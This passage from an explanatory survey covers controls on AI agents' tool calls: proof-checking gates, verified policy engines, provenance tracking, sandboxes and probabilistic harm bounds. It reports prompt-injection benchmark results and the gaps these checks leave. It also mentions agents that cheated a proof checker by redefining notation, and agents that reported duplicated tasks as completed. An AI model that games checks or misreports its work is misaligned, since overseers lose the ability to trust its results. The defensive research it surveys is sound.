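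Each approval should likewise name the exact action, work once and expire. In EBL-Core, a permission starts as "issued" and can become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and none of those three can change back. Wu and colleagues sent 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission. In each of 100 runs, exactly one succeeded. The test used an invented transfer and ran in the memory of one program, which is a much easier setting than a bank and a company on separate computers.

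When different organisations hold the approval and the money, no single step can both check the approval and move the money. Santos-Grueiro uses a short-lived reservation, which the approval service issues for one exact action and the receiving service uses up as it makes the change. If the finance manager withdraws her approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. A shorter time limit reduces that risk, but more reservations expire unused. In one test with a limit of a tenth of a second, nearly all expired because the program sending the requests was slow, although a faster arrangement completed over 95%.

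### Retrying after an unclear result

Suppose the gate sends the payment and the connection times out. *RetryBench* (2026) lists three possibilities: the payment failed before it started, it is still running, or it finished but doesn't show up yet. Sending it again is right in the first case but pays the supplier twice in the other two.

An agent that checks the account before retrying an action can still duplicate it, because the original request may not have taken effect yet. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services over 25,930 runs, telling them to do everything exactly once. When the action had finished and only the confirmation was lost, the leading models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported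 the task as completed.

Li proves that better models won't remove the second problem. Until a delayed request arrives, the account looks the same as it would if the request had vanished. An agent that eventually resends a vanished request will therefore also resend a delayed one, if the delay is long enough. Waiting solves this only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few do.

The established way to prevent duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If the service has already carried out a request with that label, it returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. When Li's services accepted a key for every change, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. With a program that attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs did everything exactly once. The gate is the natural place to run that program, since it already sends the payment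 and can resend it with the same key without asking the agent for a new proof.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. A retry that falls into the next interval would get a new key and could cause a second payment. The invoice number would be a safer key for the water company because it never changes. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the gate should keep the 4,820 euros reserved and have a person find out what happened.

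### Tools whose effects nobody can list

Unlike a payment tool, which only makes payments, a command line can start any program on the computer. Nobody can list its effects beforehand, so the gate has no fixed standard form to translate a command into. Web browsers and tools that run code have the same problem. The company can refuse such tools, isolate them or require a proof for every use.

Refusal is the easiest to enforce. *aiAuthZ* includes a program that inspects an agent's settings and reports a failure if the agent has built-in command, file or web tools that overlap with the gateway's. Refusal also makes the agent less capable. In the L3M tests, removing the command tool cut the agent's pass rate by about a third.

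Putting every command in the top tier usually means refusing it, because the gate would need a formal model of each program the command could start, and nobody has written one for most programs. LeanGuard also had calls it could not model. Proof is practical only for a few narrow forms of command, such as deleting files in one named folder.

Isolation lets the agent use the command line freely in a sealed environment and puts the check at the exits. *aiAuthZ* offers a setup in which the agent can reach only the gateway over the network and cannot access the host computer's files. Anthropic likewise combines sandboxes or virtual machines with limits on file access and network traffic. In *Kairos*, a monitor watches everything that enters or leaves, whichever tool the agent used. When it can't yet decide whether an effect is authorised, it keeps changes in a temporary copy and delays outgoing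 messages. If the effect turns out to be unauthorised, the monitor discards the held changes and messages and tells the agent, which might otherwise carry on as though the action had happened.

A monitor at that level covers more actions but has less information about each one. It may have to infer from a network request that the request is a payment and who asked for it. For the water company, the best arrangement is probably an isolated command line with no route to the bank, the live databases or the pumps, plus separate tools for those three, with every call to them going through the gate. Each remaining connection out of the isolated environment needs its own tier. A connection to one approved file server is easy to classify, but a connection to any web address would be another general-purpose tool.

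## Proofs that accompany each action

Every payment has to pass through the gate, so the gate needs a way to tell safe payments from unsafe ones. Under the strict form of the hybrid, the gate writes down the proof obligation for each call, and the agent has to supply a proof. If a small checker finds the proof valid, the gate makes the payment. Otherwise, the payment isn't made and the agent can try again.

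Ciliberto and colleagues worked out this design in detail in October 2026, building on proof-carrying code. Their gate, the Airlock, is the agent's only route to the outside world and holds the credentials, like the water company's gate. It also holds anything else the rules protect, which in their travel example includes the customer's passport and a 300-euro deposit for the travel agency.

### Why checking is easier than finding

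Suppose the water company has forty invoices to pay from three accounts, and each account must keep a minimum balance. There are more than ten billion billion ways to assign the invoices to the accounts, and the agent may have to search for a long time to find one that works. Once it has, anybody can check the answer by adding up the payments from each account and comparing the totals with the balances. Proofs are similar. Finding one may take a long search or an ingenious intermediate result, but every step in a finished proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so the checker only has to work through the steps. In practice, finding a solution to a problem like the invoice one is usually harder than checking it, though nobody has proved that it must be (this is the P versus NP question).

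*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) contains a proof about programs that filter the output of a language model able to produce any text. Such a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so blocking everything forbidden means also blocking infinitely many harmless outputs. The Airlock has the same limit, because it refuses a safe call if the agent can't prove that the call is safe. But it only has to check the agent's proof, so a better prover can get more safe calls through without any change to the checker.

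The company therefore doesn't have to trust the agent, or whichever program the agent uses to find proofs, but it does have to make sure that the agent proves the right statement. Lean lets people define their own notation, so a submission can change what the symbols in a statement mean until the statement amounts to "true", which is easy to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that cheated a Lean submission system in this way. They propose that the Airlock build the statement itself from the agreed definitions, preferably in the checker's internal language, where the agent's notation has no effect. A company worried about bugs in the checker can require several independently written checkers to accept each proof, so that an invalid proof gets through only if all of them wrongly accept it.

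### What the agent has to prove

The statement has four parts. The table applies them to paying invoices under the company's monthly cap of 20,000 euros, assuming the bank charges at most 50 euros per payment.

| Ingredient | Notation | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | The amounts spent and pending this month |
| Constraint | C(s) | Spent plus pending is at most 20,000 euros |
| Tool model | D(i, s, s′) | After a request to pay i euros, the amount spent is either unchanged or higher by i plus a fee from 0 to 50 |
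| View | View(s) | The amount spent |

The state records only what the rules concern, and the constraint is the safety specification. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, could bring about state s′ at some moment while it runs. The model therefore has to cover states during a call as well as at its end, every answer the bank might give, and anything other people might do to the account meanwhile. It must include every outcome that could happen, though it may also include some that never do. The view is the part of the state that the agent can see.

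The agent has to prove that every modelled outcome keeps the constraint:

Keeps(i, s): for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′).

It also has to prove that the model includes at least one outcome:

Possible(i, s): there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′).

The second condition stops the gate from approving actions that the model doesn't cover. Suppose the engineers modelled only payments to registered suppliers. A payment to a stranger would then have no modelled outcomes, so "every modelled outcome keeps the cap" would be true only because there were no outcomes to check. Without the second condition, the gate would approve the payment.

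Engineers can use the same condition to add prerequisites to a tool. In the travel contract, the tool that pays out the agency's deposit has modelled outcomes only when the hotel has confirmed all three nights and the customer has a visa. Once the agency's agent proves both, it can collect the money and the customer can't withhold it.

The agent sees only the view, so its proof has to cover every state that it can't rule out. The full obligation for a call with input i and view v is:

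Obligation(i, v): for every state s, if View(s) = v and C(s), then Possible(i, s) and Keeps(i, s).

The agent may assume that the constraint holds at the start, because the earlier calls had to preserve it.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no other safe gate with the same models and view could allow more calls than the Airlock. Their travel contract has a budget of 2,000 euros for three nights. A fixed rule of at most 600 euros per night keeps to the budget but forbids one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which would cost only 1,900. The Airlock lets the agent book those nights as long as it can prove that each booking stays within the budget.

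### The 4,800-euro invoice

Suppose the company has spent 14,900 euros this month and nothing is pending. The agent has to prove that 14,900 + 4,800 + f is at most 20,000 for every fee f from 0 to 50. The proof must also cover the case where the payment fails and the total stays at 14,900. The largest possible total is 19,750 euros, so the statement is true. Lean's built-in automation can prove arithmetic of this kind.

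Now suppose employees have cards on the same account, with up to 300 euros of pending charges that the agent can't see. The proof has to cover every pending amount from 0 to 300. In the worst case the total is 14,900 + 300 + 4,800 + 50 = 20,050 euros, so the statement is false and no valid proof exists. The gate blocks the payment even if nothing is pending.

The agent can request a tool that reads the pending charges, which gives it a new view with the exact figure. If the figure is 250 euros or less, the full payment passes. Alternatively, the agent can pay 4,500 euros now, which makes the worst case 19,750 euros, if the company's other rules let it pay an invoice in parts.

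The agent needs a source for the 300-euro limit, such as a spending limit on the cards that the engineers have included in the description of the state. Without one, the agent would know only that the cap still holds, so the pending charges could be as high as 5,100 euros. It couldn't prove that even a one-euro payment was safe.

Payments the Airlock itself makes don't cause this problem, because it reserves the money first, as the water company's gate does. In the ledger that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the Airlock never lowers or removes a reservation, so the total already includes charges that arrive days later. If b is the total reserved so far and q is the limit of the new payment, including fees, the agent only has to prove that b + q is at most 20,000. This wastes some of the budget, since ten payments would tie up 500 euros of the cap for fees even if the bank charged none.

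### Changes while the agent looks for a proof

Finding a proof takes time, and the state can change before the agent finishes. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore have the agent prove that its call will still be safe after a limited number of changes.

Between the agent's calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step that the agent can't start or alter. This step reads the current state and then waits for a fixed period, corrects something that has come too close to a limit, or closes the contract in an agreed way, such as refunding the customer.

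One of their examples is an agent that runs jobs on rented computers. If the bill so far is b, the jobs cost r per hour and stopping them takes h hours, the constraint is that b + r × h must stay within the budget, so the company always has enough money left to stop them. With a budget of 1,000 euros, a cost of 30 euros an hour and half an hour to stop, another hour of work followed by stopping could add 45 euros to the bill. The control step can therefore safely wait another hour only if the bill is at most 955 euros. If the bill is higher, it stops the jobs.

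After each control step, the Airlock publishes a new view. The agent's request names the view that the proof relies on and a number n, the most control steps that may pass before the call runs. Write Reach(n, s, s′) if at most n control steps could lead from state s to state s′. The agent then has to prove a delayed obligation:

Delayed(i, v, n): for all states s and s′, if View(s) = v, C(s) and Reach(n, s, s′), then Possible(i, s′) and Keeps(i, s′).

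Suppose the agent can see everything on the company's account, but the text messages that warn customers about burst pipes can add as much as 40 euros per control step. The worst-case total for the invoice after n steps is now 19,750 + 40n euros. That is 19,990 euros for six steps and 20,030 for seven, so the agent can prove the payment safe for a delay of up to six steps. If finding and checking the proof takes longer, the agent has to start again from a newer view.

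A request must rely on a view that the Airlock published after the agent's last call, and only control steps may come between that view and the new call. Each accepted proof allows one call. The agent therefore can't prove a second payment safe until it has seen the effect of the first.

### Why the constraint holds for any agent

The main theorem is that the constraint holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The proof is by induction on the operations. The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraint. Suppose the constraint holds when some later operation begins. If the operation is a control step, the engineers proved before the contract began that such steps preserve the constraint. If it is a call by the agent, the checker has accepted a proof, so the delayed obligation is true.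 That obligation covers the actual state, so every state during the call satisfies the constraint. The next operation therefore also begins in a state that satisfies it.

This argument does not depend on what the agent wants or how well it reasons, so the company can replace the agent's model without proving anything again. The theorem assumes that the checker is sound, that the tool models cover everything the tools can do, that the control step has its own valid proof and that the Airlock's software runs as written. A further theorem extends the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the outside world, under conditions that somebody has to establish for each installation. One condition is complete mediation, which means that the agent can act on the outside world only through the Airlock. If the agent could reach the bank directly, the models would have to include every payment it might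 make that way, and hardly any obligation would be true.

The hybrid has to adjust for this because it lets some calls run without a proof. If the water company exempted small payments, the agent could make them at any time, so the cap would no longer be guaranteed. Ciliberto and colleagues allow for actions outside the proof requirement as long as the models cover all their possible effects. The company could therefore set aside 200 euros of the cap for exempt payments, have the gate enforce that limit with a running total, and require proofs that everything else stays within 19,800 euros. The invoice would still pass, with a worst case of 19,750 euros. Calls that can't change anything in the constraint, such as reading the pump log, can be exempted without an allowance.

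The theorem guarantees safety but not progress. An Airlock that refused every request would satisfy it, but no invoices would be paid. Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean mechanisation of their definitions and proofs, so a computer has checked the logic, but they have not tested how much useful work agents can do under the system. Their travel example is an illustration with schematic proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues say that a proper trial should count completed tasks as well as violations and refusals, because otherwise a system that refused everything would look successful. Until someone runs such a trial, the effort needed to find proofs for realistic tasks is unknown.

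### Conditions before and after each action

An earlier design, described in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), requires less of the agent. It is based on Hoare logic, a method for reasoning about programs that describes each step by what must be true before and after it. For deleting a file, the precondition might be that the file is in a permitted folder, belongs to the user and is more than thirty days old. The agent proposes an action, and software written in Lean checks the precondition, carries out the action, checks the postcondition and issues a certificate. Certificates for successive actions form a chain, in which each action must start from exactly the state in which the last one ended.

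A program must be able to evaluate the conditions, so the agent doesn't need to search for a proof. This makes the system much easier to use than the Airlock but limits the rules it can enforce. The Airlock requires a proof about every modelled outcome before the call runs, whereas a postcondition can reveal a bad outcome only after it has happened. Checking afterwards may be good enough for a file with a backup, but only the precondition could prevent a loss on the invoice.

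Koomullil also intends to cover messages, but tested only file operations. The Airlock's state lists every document sent and its recipient, and the constraint requires every entry to be on an approved list. The agent then only has to prove that the new document and recipient pair is approved. The model counts a document as disclosed even if delivery fails partway, since the recipient may have seen some of it.

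In the file test, a GPT-5 agent worked on tasks such as cleaning up folders. Koomullil originally planned to trick the agent with planted instructions, but it refused to follow them more than 95% of the time, which would have left the gate little to block. Koomullil instead inserted 18 unsafe actions into the agent's runs. The Lean gate blocked 12 of them, a list of forbidden command patterns blocked five, and with no gate all 18 went ahead. None of the three setups blocked any of six legitimate actions, such as deletions, but with so few cases the true rate of wrongful blocking could be as high as 39%.

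The gate fell short of the 95% target that Koomullil had set before the test because it let six unsafe actions through. Five were deletions made under a rule that allowed up to five, and the gate did block the sixth deletion. The other moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files didn't include the file's age. The gate enforced the rules correctly, but the rules didn't cover everything the test counted as unsafe. A gate that required the agent to find proofs would have let the same six through if its constraint had the same gaps.

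### Bounding the chance of harm

Some rules are too vague for either design, such as a rule that an email must not mislead the clerk who reads it. As a partial solution, Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties agree in advance on an expert, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and the Airlock records its verdicts. In the travel contract, the agent may book a hotel only if the expert has rated it at least 7 out of 10. If the agent asks again with the same evidence, it gets the recorded rating, so it can't keep asking until the rating improves. The proof establishes that the expert gave the hotel at least a 7, but the expert could be wrong about the hotel.

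Another possibility is to estimate the probability that an action does harm and refuse the action if the estimate is too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail of this kind. Because the estimate may be wrong, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a number that the true probability of harm is unlikely to exceed.

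The method keeps many theories about how the world works and weights each by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Each theory implies a probability that the action does harm. Averaging these probabilities can hide a high one from a correct theory with a low weight, while always using the highest would block nearly every action. The method therefore uses the highest probability among the theories that are still plausible.

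To decide which are plausible, they rank the theories by weight and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose the true theory is on the list, and its weight before any data was w. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set,

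and this holds for every action at every time. The data needn't come from a stable or random process.

Take an email that asks a clerk to update a supplier's bank details, with three invented theories about clerks that started with equal weights:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Probability that the email does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks confirm every change by phone | 70% | 0.1% |
| Clerks confirm only unusual changes | 25% | 1% |
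| Clerks act on anything that looks official | 5% | 20% |

The weighted average is about 1.3%, so a company that accepts up to 2% would send the email. With α at 0.1, the set contains the first two theories and the bound is 1%. The company still sends the email, but the bound is guaranteed to hold only about 70% of the time. With α at 0.04, the guarantee rises to about 88%, but the third theory joins the set and the bound jumps to 20%, so the company doesn't send the email. A 99% guarantee would require α below about 0.0033, which would add theories with very little weight to the set. If clerks behave in a way that none of the three theories describes, the guarantee doesn't apply.

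Bengio and colleagues ran a small test of the method in a simulated game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a threshold set off an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games, low values of α produced few explosions but little reward, because the guardrail rejected almost every action. Values close to 1 led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

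Small risks also add up over many actions, as small errors in a world model do. In the game, even a guardrail using the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that limit would give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) addresses part of this problem by computing an upper bound on the probability that the agent's full sequence of tool calls reaches an unsafe state.

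Newer work has the same difficulty. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a model to predict what will happen without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail then withholds any output that the model predicts would raise the chance of harm, compared with staying silent, by more than a set amount. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't favour them much. Their bound is the product of two numbers, one for each condition, but they acknowledge that nobody can compute either in practice. They also have to assume that the outputs the guardrail accepts don't together cause too much harm.

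Their analysis also assumes that withholding an output is safe. This is usually true of an email but not of the chlorine dose, since refusing to raise it could leave bacteria in the water. A proof requirement has the same weakness without a safe fallback, which the Airlock's control step is partly meant to provide.

When a bound is based on an agent's own record, engineers also have to measure the probabilities again whenever the underlying model changes, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out. The proof about the invoice would stay valid, since it depends on the amounts and not on which agent asked to pay. Emails have no such proof, so the water company could use an estimated probability of harm to choose which drafts a person reads before they are sent.

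## Rules verified once and applied to every action

The Airlock needs a new proof for every call. The other main design is the verified decision procedure, in which engineers write the proofs before the agent starts work. People write a policy, a set of rules about which calls may run, and a program applies it to each call, usually within a few milliseconds.

One proof can cover every payment under the monthly cap. Suppose the water company's gate tracks the total t already spent or reserved, and its rule allows a payment of a euros if t + a + 50 is at most 20,000. Engineers prove once that any payment the rule allows keeps the total within the cap, for every t, every a and every fee from 0 to 50 euros. With 14,900 euros spent, the 4,800-euro invoice passes, as it did at the Airlock, but here the agent only has to request the payment.

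Whoever writes a fixed rule has to anticipate every case, though. Because 300 euros of card charges may be pending, a safe rule adds 300 to every total, so the invoice fails even after the agent has read that only 100 euros are pending. The Airlock would accept a proof in that case. The rule's author could add a rule for this case and another for the next, each with its own proof. But a fixed rule always gives an answer, whereas a search for a proof may never finish.

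Two different statements can stand behind the claim that such a system is verified:

1. If the program answers yes, the call satisfies the policy.
2. If a call satisfies the policy, every modelled outcome keeps the constraint.

The proof about the cap establishes both. Most published systems prove at most the first, so the policy's author is responsible for the second.

### How LeanGuard decides

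Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, built a gate whose rules and decision program are both written in Lean. The agent makes ordinary tool calls and never writes Lean itself. Before each decision, the software around the gate collects facts from the company's own systems, such as who owns an order and whether it has shipped. An email claiming that the customer has already agreed doesn't count as a fact. The policy contains three kinds of rule:

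- A permit says that a type of call may run. A call without a permit fails.
- A requirement adds a condition, such as that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange.
- A prohibition blocks a call outright.

A call runs only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds and no prohibition applies. A broad permit therefore can't override an unmet requirement.

Rules can also refer to the past. ONCE means that something happened earlier, PREVIOUS means that a condition was true at the last relevant event, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some event. The water company could require that the assistant has read an invoice before paying it, or that a pump has stayed in manual mode since the operator approved the change. Rule writers can add a time limit and restrict a rule to events about one customer or one order, so that reading somebody else's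 invoice doesn't satisfy it.

LeanGuard blocks a call if any relevant rule produces an error, including an error caused by missing information. Suppose a rule allows payments to anyone who is not on a list of suspected fraudsters, and the list fails to load. A program that treats the missing list as empty would find no match and allow the payment. LeanGuard treats the failure as an error rather than a "no", so it blocks the payment.

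Sankar and colleagues define what the rules mean separately from the program that applies them. They then prove the first of the two statements, that for every history the program allows a call exactly when the definition does, even when data is missing. Lean checks these proofs when somebody builds the policy, so individual calls need no proof. For one set of policies, they also prove something closer to the second statement, namely that every allowed call has a valid grant of authority for each of its effects and, where the rules require it, an unused confirmation. That theorem concerns who authorised a call, so an authorised payment could still be a mistake.

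### Ordinary customer service with LeanGuard

τ²-bench is a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company under written company rules. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft Lean versions of the rules that a gate could enforce, then corrected them by hand. The result was 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines. They ran 278 tasks with each of five Qwen models, from a very small one to a mid-sized one.

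Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, across 28 of the 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, no forbidden calls took effect. This was guaranteed, because the same rules determine what LeanGuard blocks and what counts as forbidden. A language model judged the runs against the full written policy and found a violation in 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of guarded ones. These figures are rough because the model was one of the five being tested and sometimes overlooked facts that LeanGuard had checked.

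Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. It fell 7.9 points in retail and rose slightly in the other two businesses. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls, which may explain part of the loss. When LeanGuard refused calls without giving a reason, success fell to 68.9%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Telling the agent which rule it had broken also raised the number of refused actions it later carried out properly from 34 to 48.

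The guard therefore prevented a violation in about 2% of runs but lowered task success by perhaps two points. A shop could reasonably go without it for exchanges worth 20 euros, but it looks worthwhile for payments of 4,800 euros.

### LeanGuard under attack

DTap tests agents under deliberate attack. In a direct attack, the harmful instruction is in the request itself, and in an indirect one it is in something the agent reads. Here Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything.

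| Field | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0% | 64.3% → 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0% | 35.6% → 0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0% | 55.0% → 0% |
| File system | 22.2% → 3.0% | No direct attacks in the test |
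| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8% with LeanGuard. The zeros for travel, finance and legal are weak evidence for the rules, because an agent that can't book any flight also can't book a fraudulent one. The telecom result is more informative, because ordinary telecom tasks rarely change anything and the rules could stop attacks without stopping work. About half of the lost tasks were medical ones in which the agent first had to register the patient, which the setup forbade. The rates also leave out runs that the benchmark couldn't score, and there were more of those with LeanGuard (1,832) than without it (1,336).

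A realistic company would grant some permission to write, so its results should fall between these extremes. Even then, some calls would fail because nobody can predict what they will do. For this reason, LeanGuard stopped 2,728 general shell commands and 835 orders to buy or sell a stock at the market price, whatever it was. A gate that must keep spending under a cap can't approve an order with no maximum price.

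LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded, and in 158 of them it allowed no tool calls at all. The agent did harm through what it wrote, by misstating a bill, asking for a customer's passport details on a false pretext or giving a manipulated diagnosis. Among the customer-service and travel attacks that are scored on text alone, 30.2% succeeded with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. A stricter rule about tools wouldn't change these rates much.

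### Repairing a refused call

Because the rules are Lean programs, Lean can also search for a corrected version of a refused call. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent asks to spend 70, the search can return a request for 40, with a proof that the policy allows it. The policy's author has to specify which changes preserve what the user wanted.

Sankar and colleagues tried this on 1,613 refusals recorded in the τ²-bench runs. Changing the call's details would not have helped in 1,361 of them, because the agent needed another tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, or shouldn't have acted at all. For 88 of the other 252, Lean found a repair and proved it acceptable. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the repairs, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown. But in 22 of the 88 cases the agent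 later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with seven of the other 66.

The search took a median of 2 milliseconds, and checking the proof it found took about 8. Each repair is a small theorem about a single call, so these times suggest that the Airlock's proofs could be nearly as fast as fixed rules when the statement is simple arithmetic, but they aren't evidence of how long harder statements would take.

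### Cedar at Amazon's gateway

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a version of this design. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service on 3 March 2026. The service checks agents' tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code, using rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for deciding who may do what. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that a Cedar rule begins with "permit" or "forbid" and names who is acting, which action they want and what it affects. The rule can also include conditions under "when" and exceptions under "unless". A separate list defines the terms that rules may use, and a validator rejects any rule that uses others.

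In Cedar, as in LeanGuard, a call with no matching permit fails, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cedar's evaluation algorithm has been formally verified. So Cedar, like LeanGuard, is guaranteed to apply the rules as written.

AWS also uses automated reasoning to check the rules themselves before a policy goes live. It looks for rules that would allow everything, block everything or have no effect (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026, *Prove It, Part 2*). This would catch a payment rule with its condition missing. It wouldn't catch a cap of 200,000 euros that somebody meant to be 20,000, because that rule still allows some payments and blocks others.

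Cedar suits questions about identity and amounts, such as whether this agent may pay this supplier up to 5,000 euros. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Cedar was built for decisions that depend little on past events, so to enforce a monthly cap the company would need other software to supply the running total. Buliani and colleagues, who work at AWS, do not report testing the gateway against attacks. Their accuracy figure of over 99% is for another AWS product, which checks a model's text output. The gateway covers only the traffic that AWS customers route through it, so the company still has to close every other path to the bank.

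### Rules about where information came from

A tool call's name and arguments don't show whether an attacker's text led the agent to make it. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE to track this. It records each message, tool call and result, and links every event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language originally designed for databases, and can follow those links back any number of steps. One rule blocks any email that goes outside the company and depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. With this rule, the water company's assistant could still answer a stranger's email or read a customer's file, but it couldn't send the file to the stranger.

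FORGE's guarantee holds if every relevant action goes through it and its record of events is accurate. Palumbo and colleagues argue for this guarantee from FORGE's design. Sankar and colleagues point out that, unlike LeanGuard, FORGE has no decision program proved correct against a separate definition of the rules. FORGE also can't detect actions that bypass the software it connects to, such as sending data over a raw network connection.

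Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and similar sources. With a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of results, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE cut that to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, which forbade any consequential call once the agent had read untrusted text, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and only 33.2% of tasks were completed. The less strict policy allowed more work by checking whether the user had requested the effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source.

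In tests with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FORGE raised average success on τ²-bench from 74.7% to 81.5% in airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail tasks. The gains came in tasks where FORGE had blocked something, probably because a refusal with a reason let the agent correct itself before it broke a rule that the benchmark scores. With 32 agents running, the monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds to make a decision.

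CaMeL goes further and separates the user's instructions from everything else the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes its two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. The other reads emails and web pages but can't change the program. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies security rules before each call, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice, the invoice can supply an amount, which may be false, but a sentence hidden in it can't add a second payment.

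The weakness is that the first model must plan before it has read anything. That works for paying an invoice but works badly for "do whatever Maria's email asks". Estimates of how much useful work is lost vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss as modest. But in tests by a competing team, described below, CaMeL completed few ordinary tasks.

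### Policies that a model drafts

Writing rules by hand for every tool and task is slow, so several systems let a language model do most of it. In *Progent*, each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, for example by allowing messages only to the user's own account. The model writes rules for each task from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. Any revision that widens the agent's rights needs approval. An ordinary program then checks each call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

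With GPT-4o, Progent cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%, while agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these runs the approver accepted every request, to simulate a careless user. Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced successful attacks on ASB to zero, which is some evidence that a company should write its most important rules itself.

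*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks drafted rules before use to make them safer. A model proposes a policy from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, then searches for any situation in which the policy would break a stated security requirement. If Z3 finds one, the model revises the policy. Otherwise, people review the policy, which then stays fixed. Z3's check is a proof about the rules, so it resembles the second statement at the start of this section.

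Z3 can search every situation because ActGov reduces each call to a short list of facts, each with a limited number of possible values. While the agent works, a language model fills in some of those facts, such as whether an address came from an untrusted email. If an attacker fools that model, the verified rules receive a false fact and may give the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with several rivals on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, agents without a defence completed 76.7% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks, and 8.6% of attacks on them succeeded. With ActGov, agents completed 60.0% of tasks and 0.7% of attacks succeeded. Agents completed 21.7% of tasks with Progent and none with CaMeL. The comparison is biased towards ActGov, because it could train its policy on other examples from the same benchmark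 and people helped to refine it. The researchers also had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup. Still, a plan made in advance could plausibly fail when the tasks keep changing.

When Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn with a policy developed on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but agents completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks. A company that connected a new tool would probably have to rebuild its policy before the agent could use the tool well.

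### Checking that an action is well formed

A simpler kind of fixed check needs no policy about what is allowed. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests whether a command can work as written. For shell commands, it uses the shell's own parser to find bad syntax, checks that the program is installed, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help text. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones, with a median time of 2.55 milliseconds. The first two steps caught half of the errors and flagged no valid commands. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails either of those steps, and giving a warning about doubtful options.

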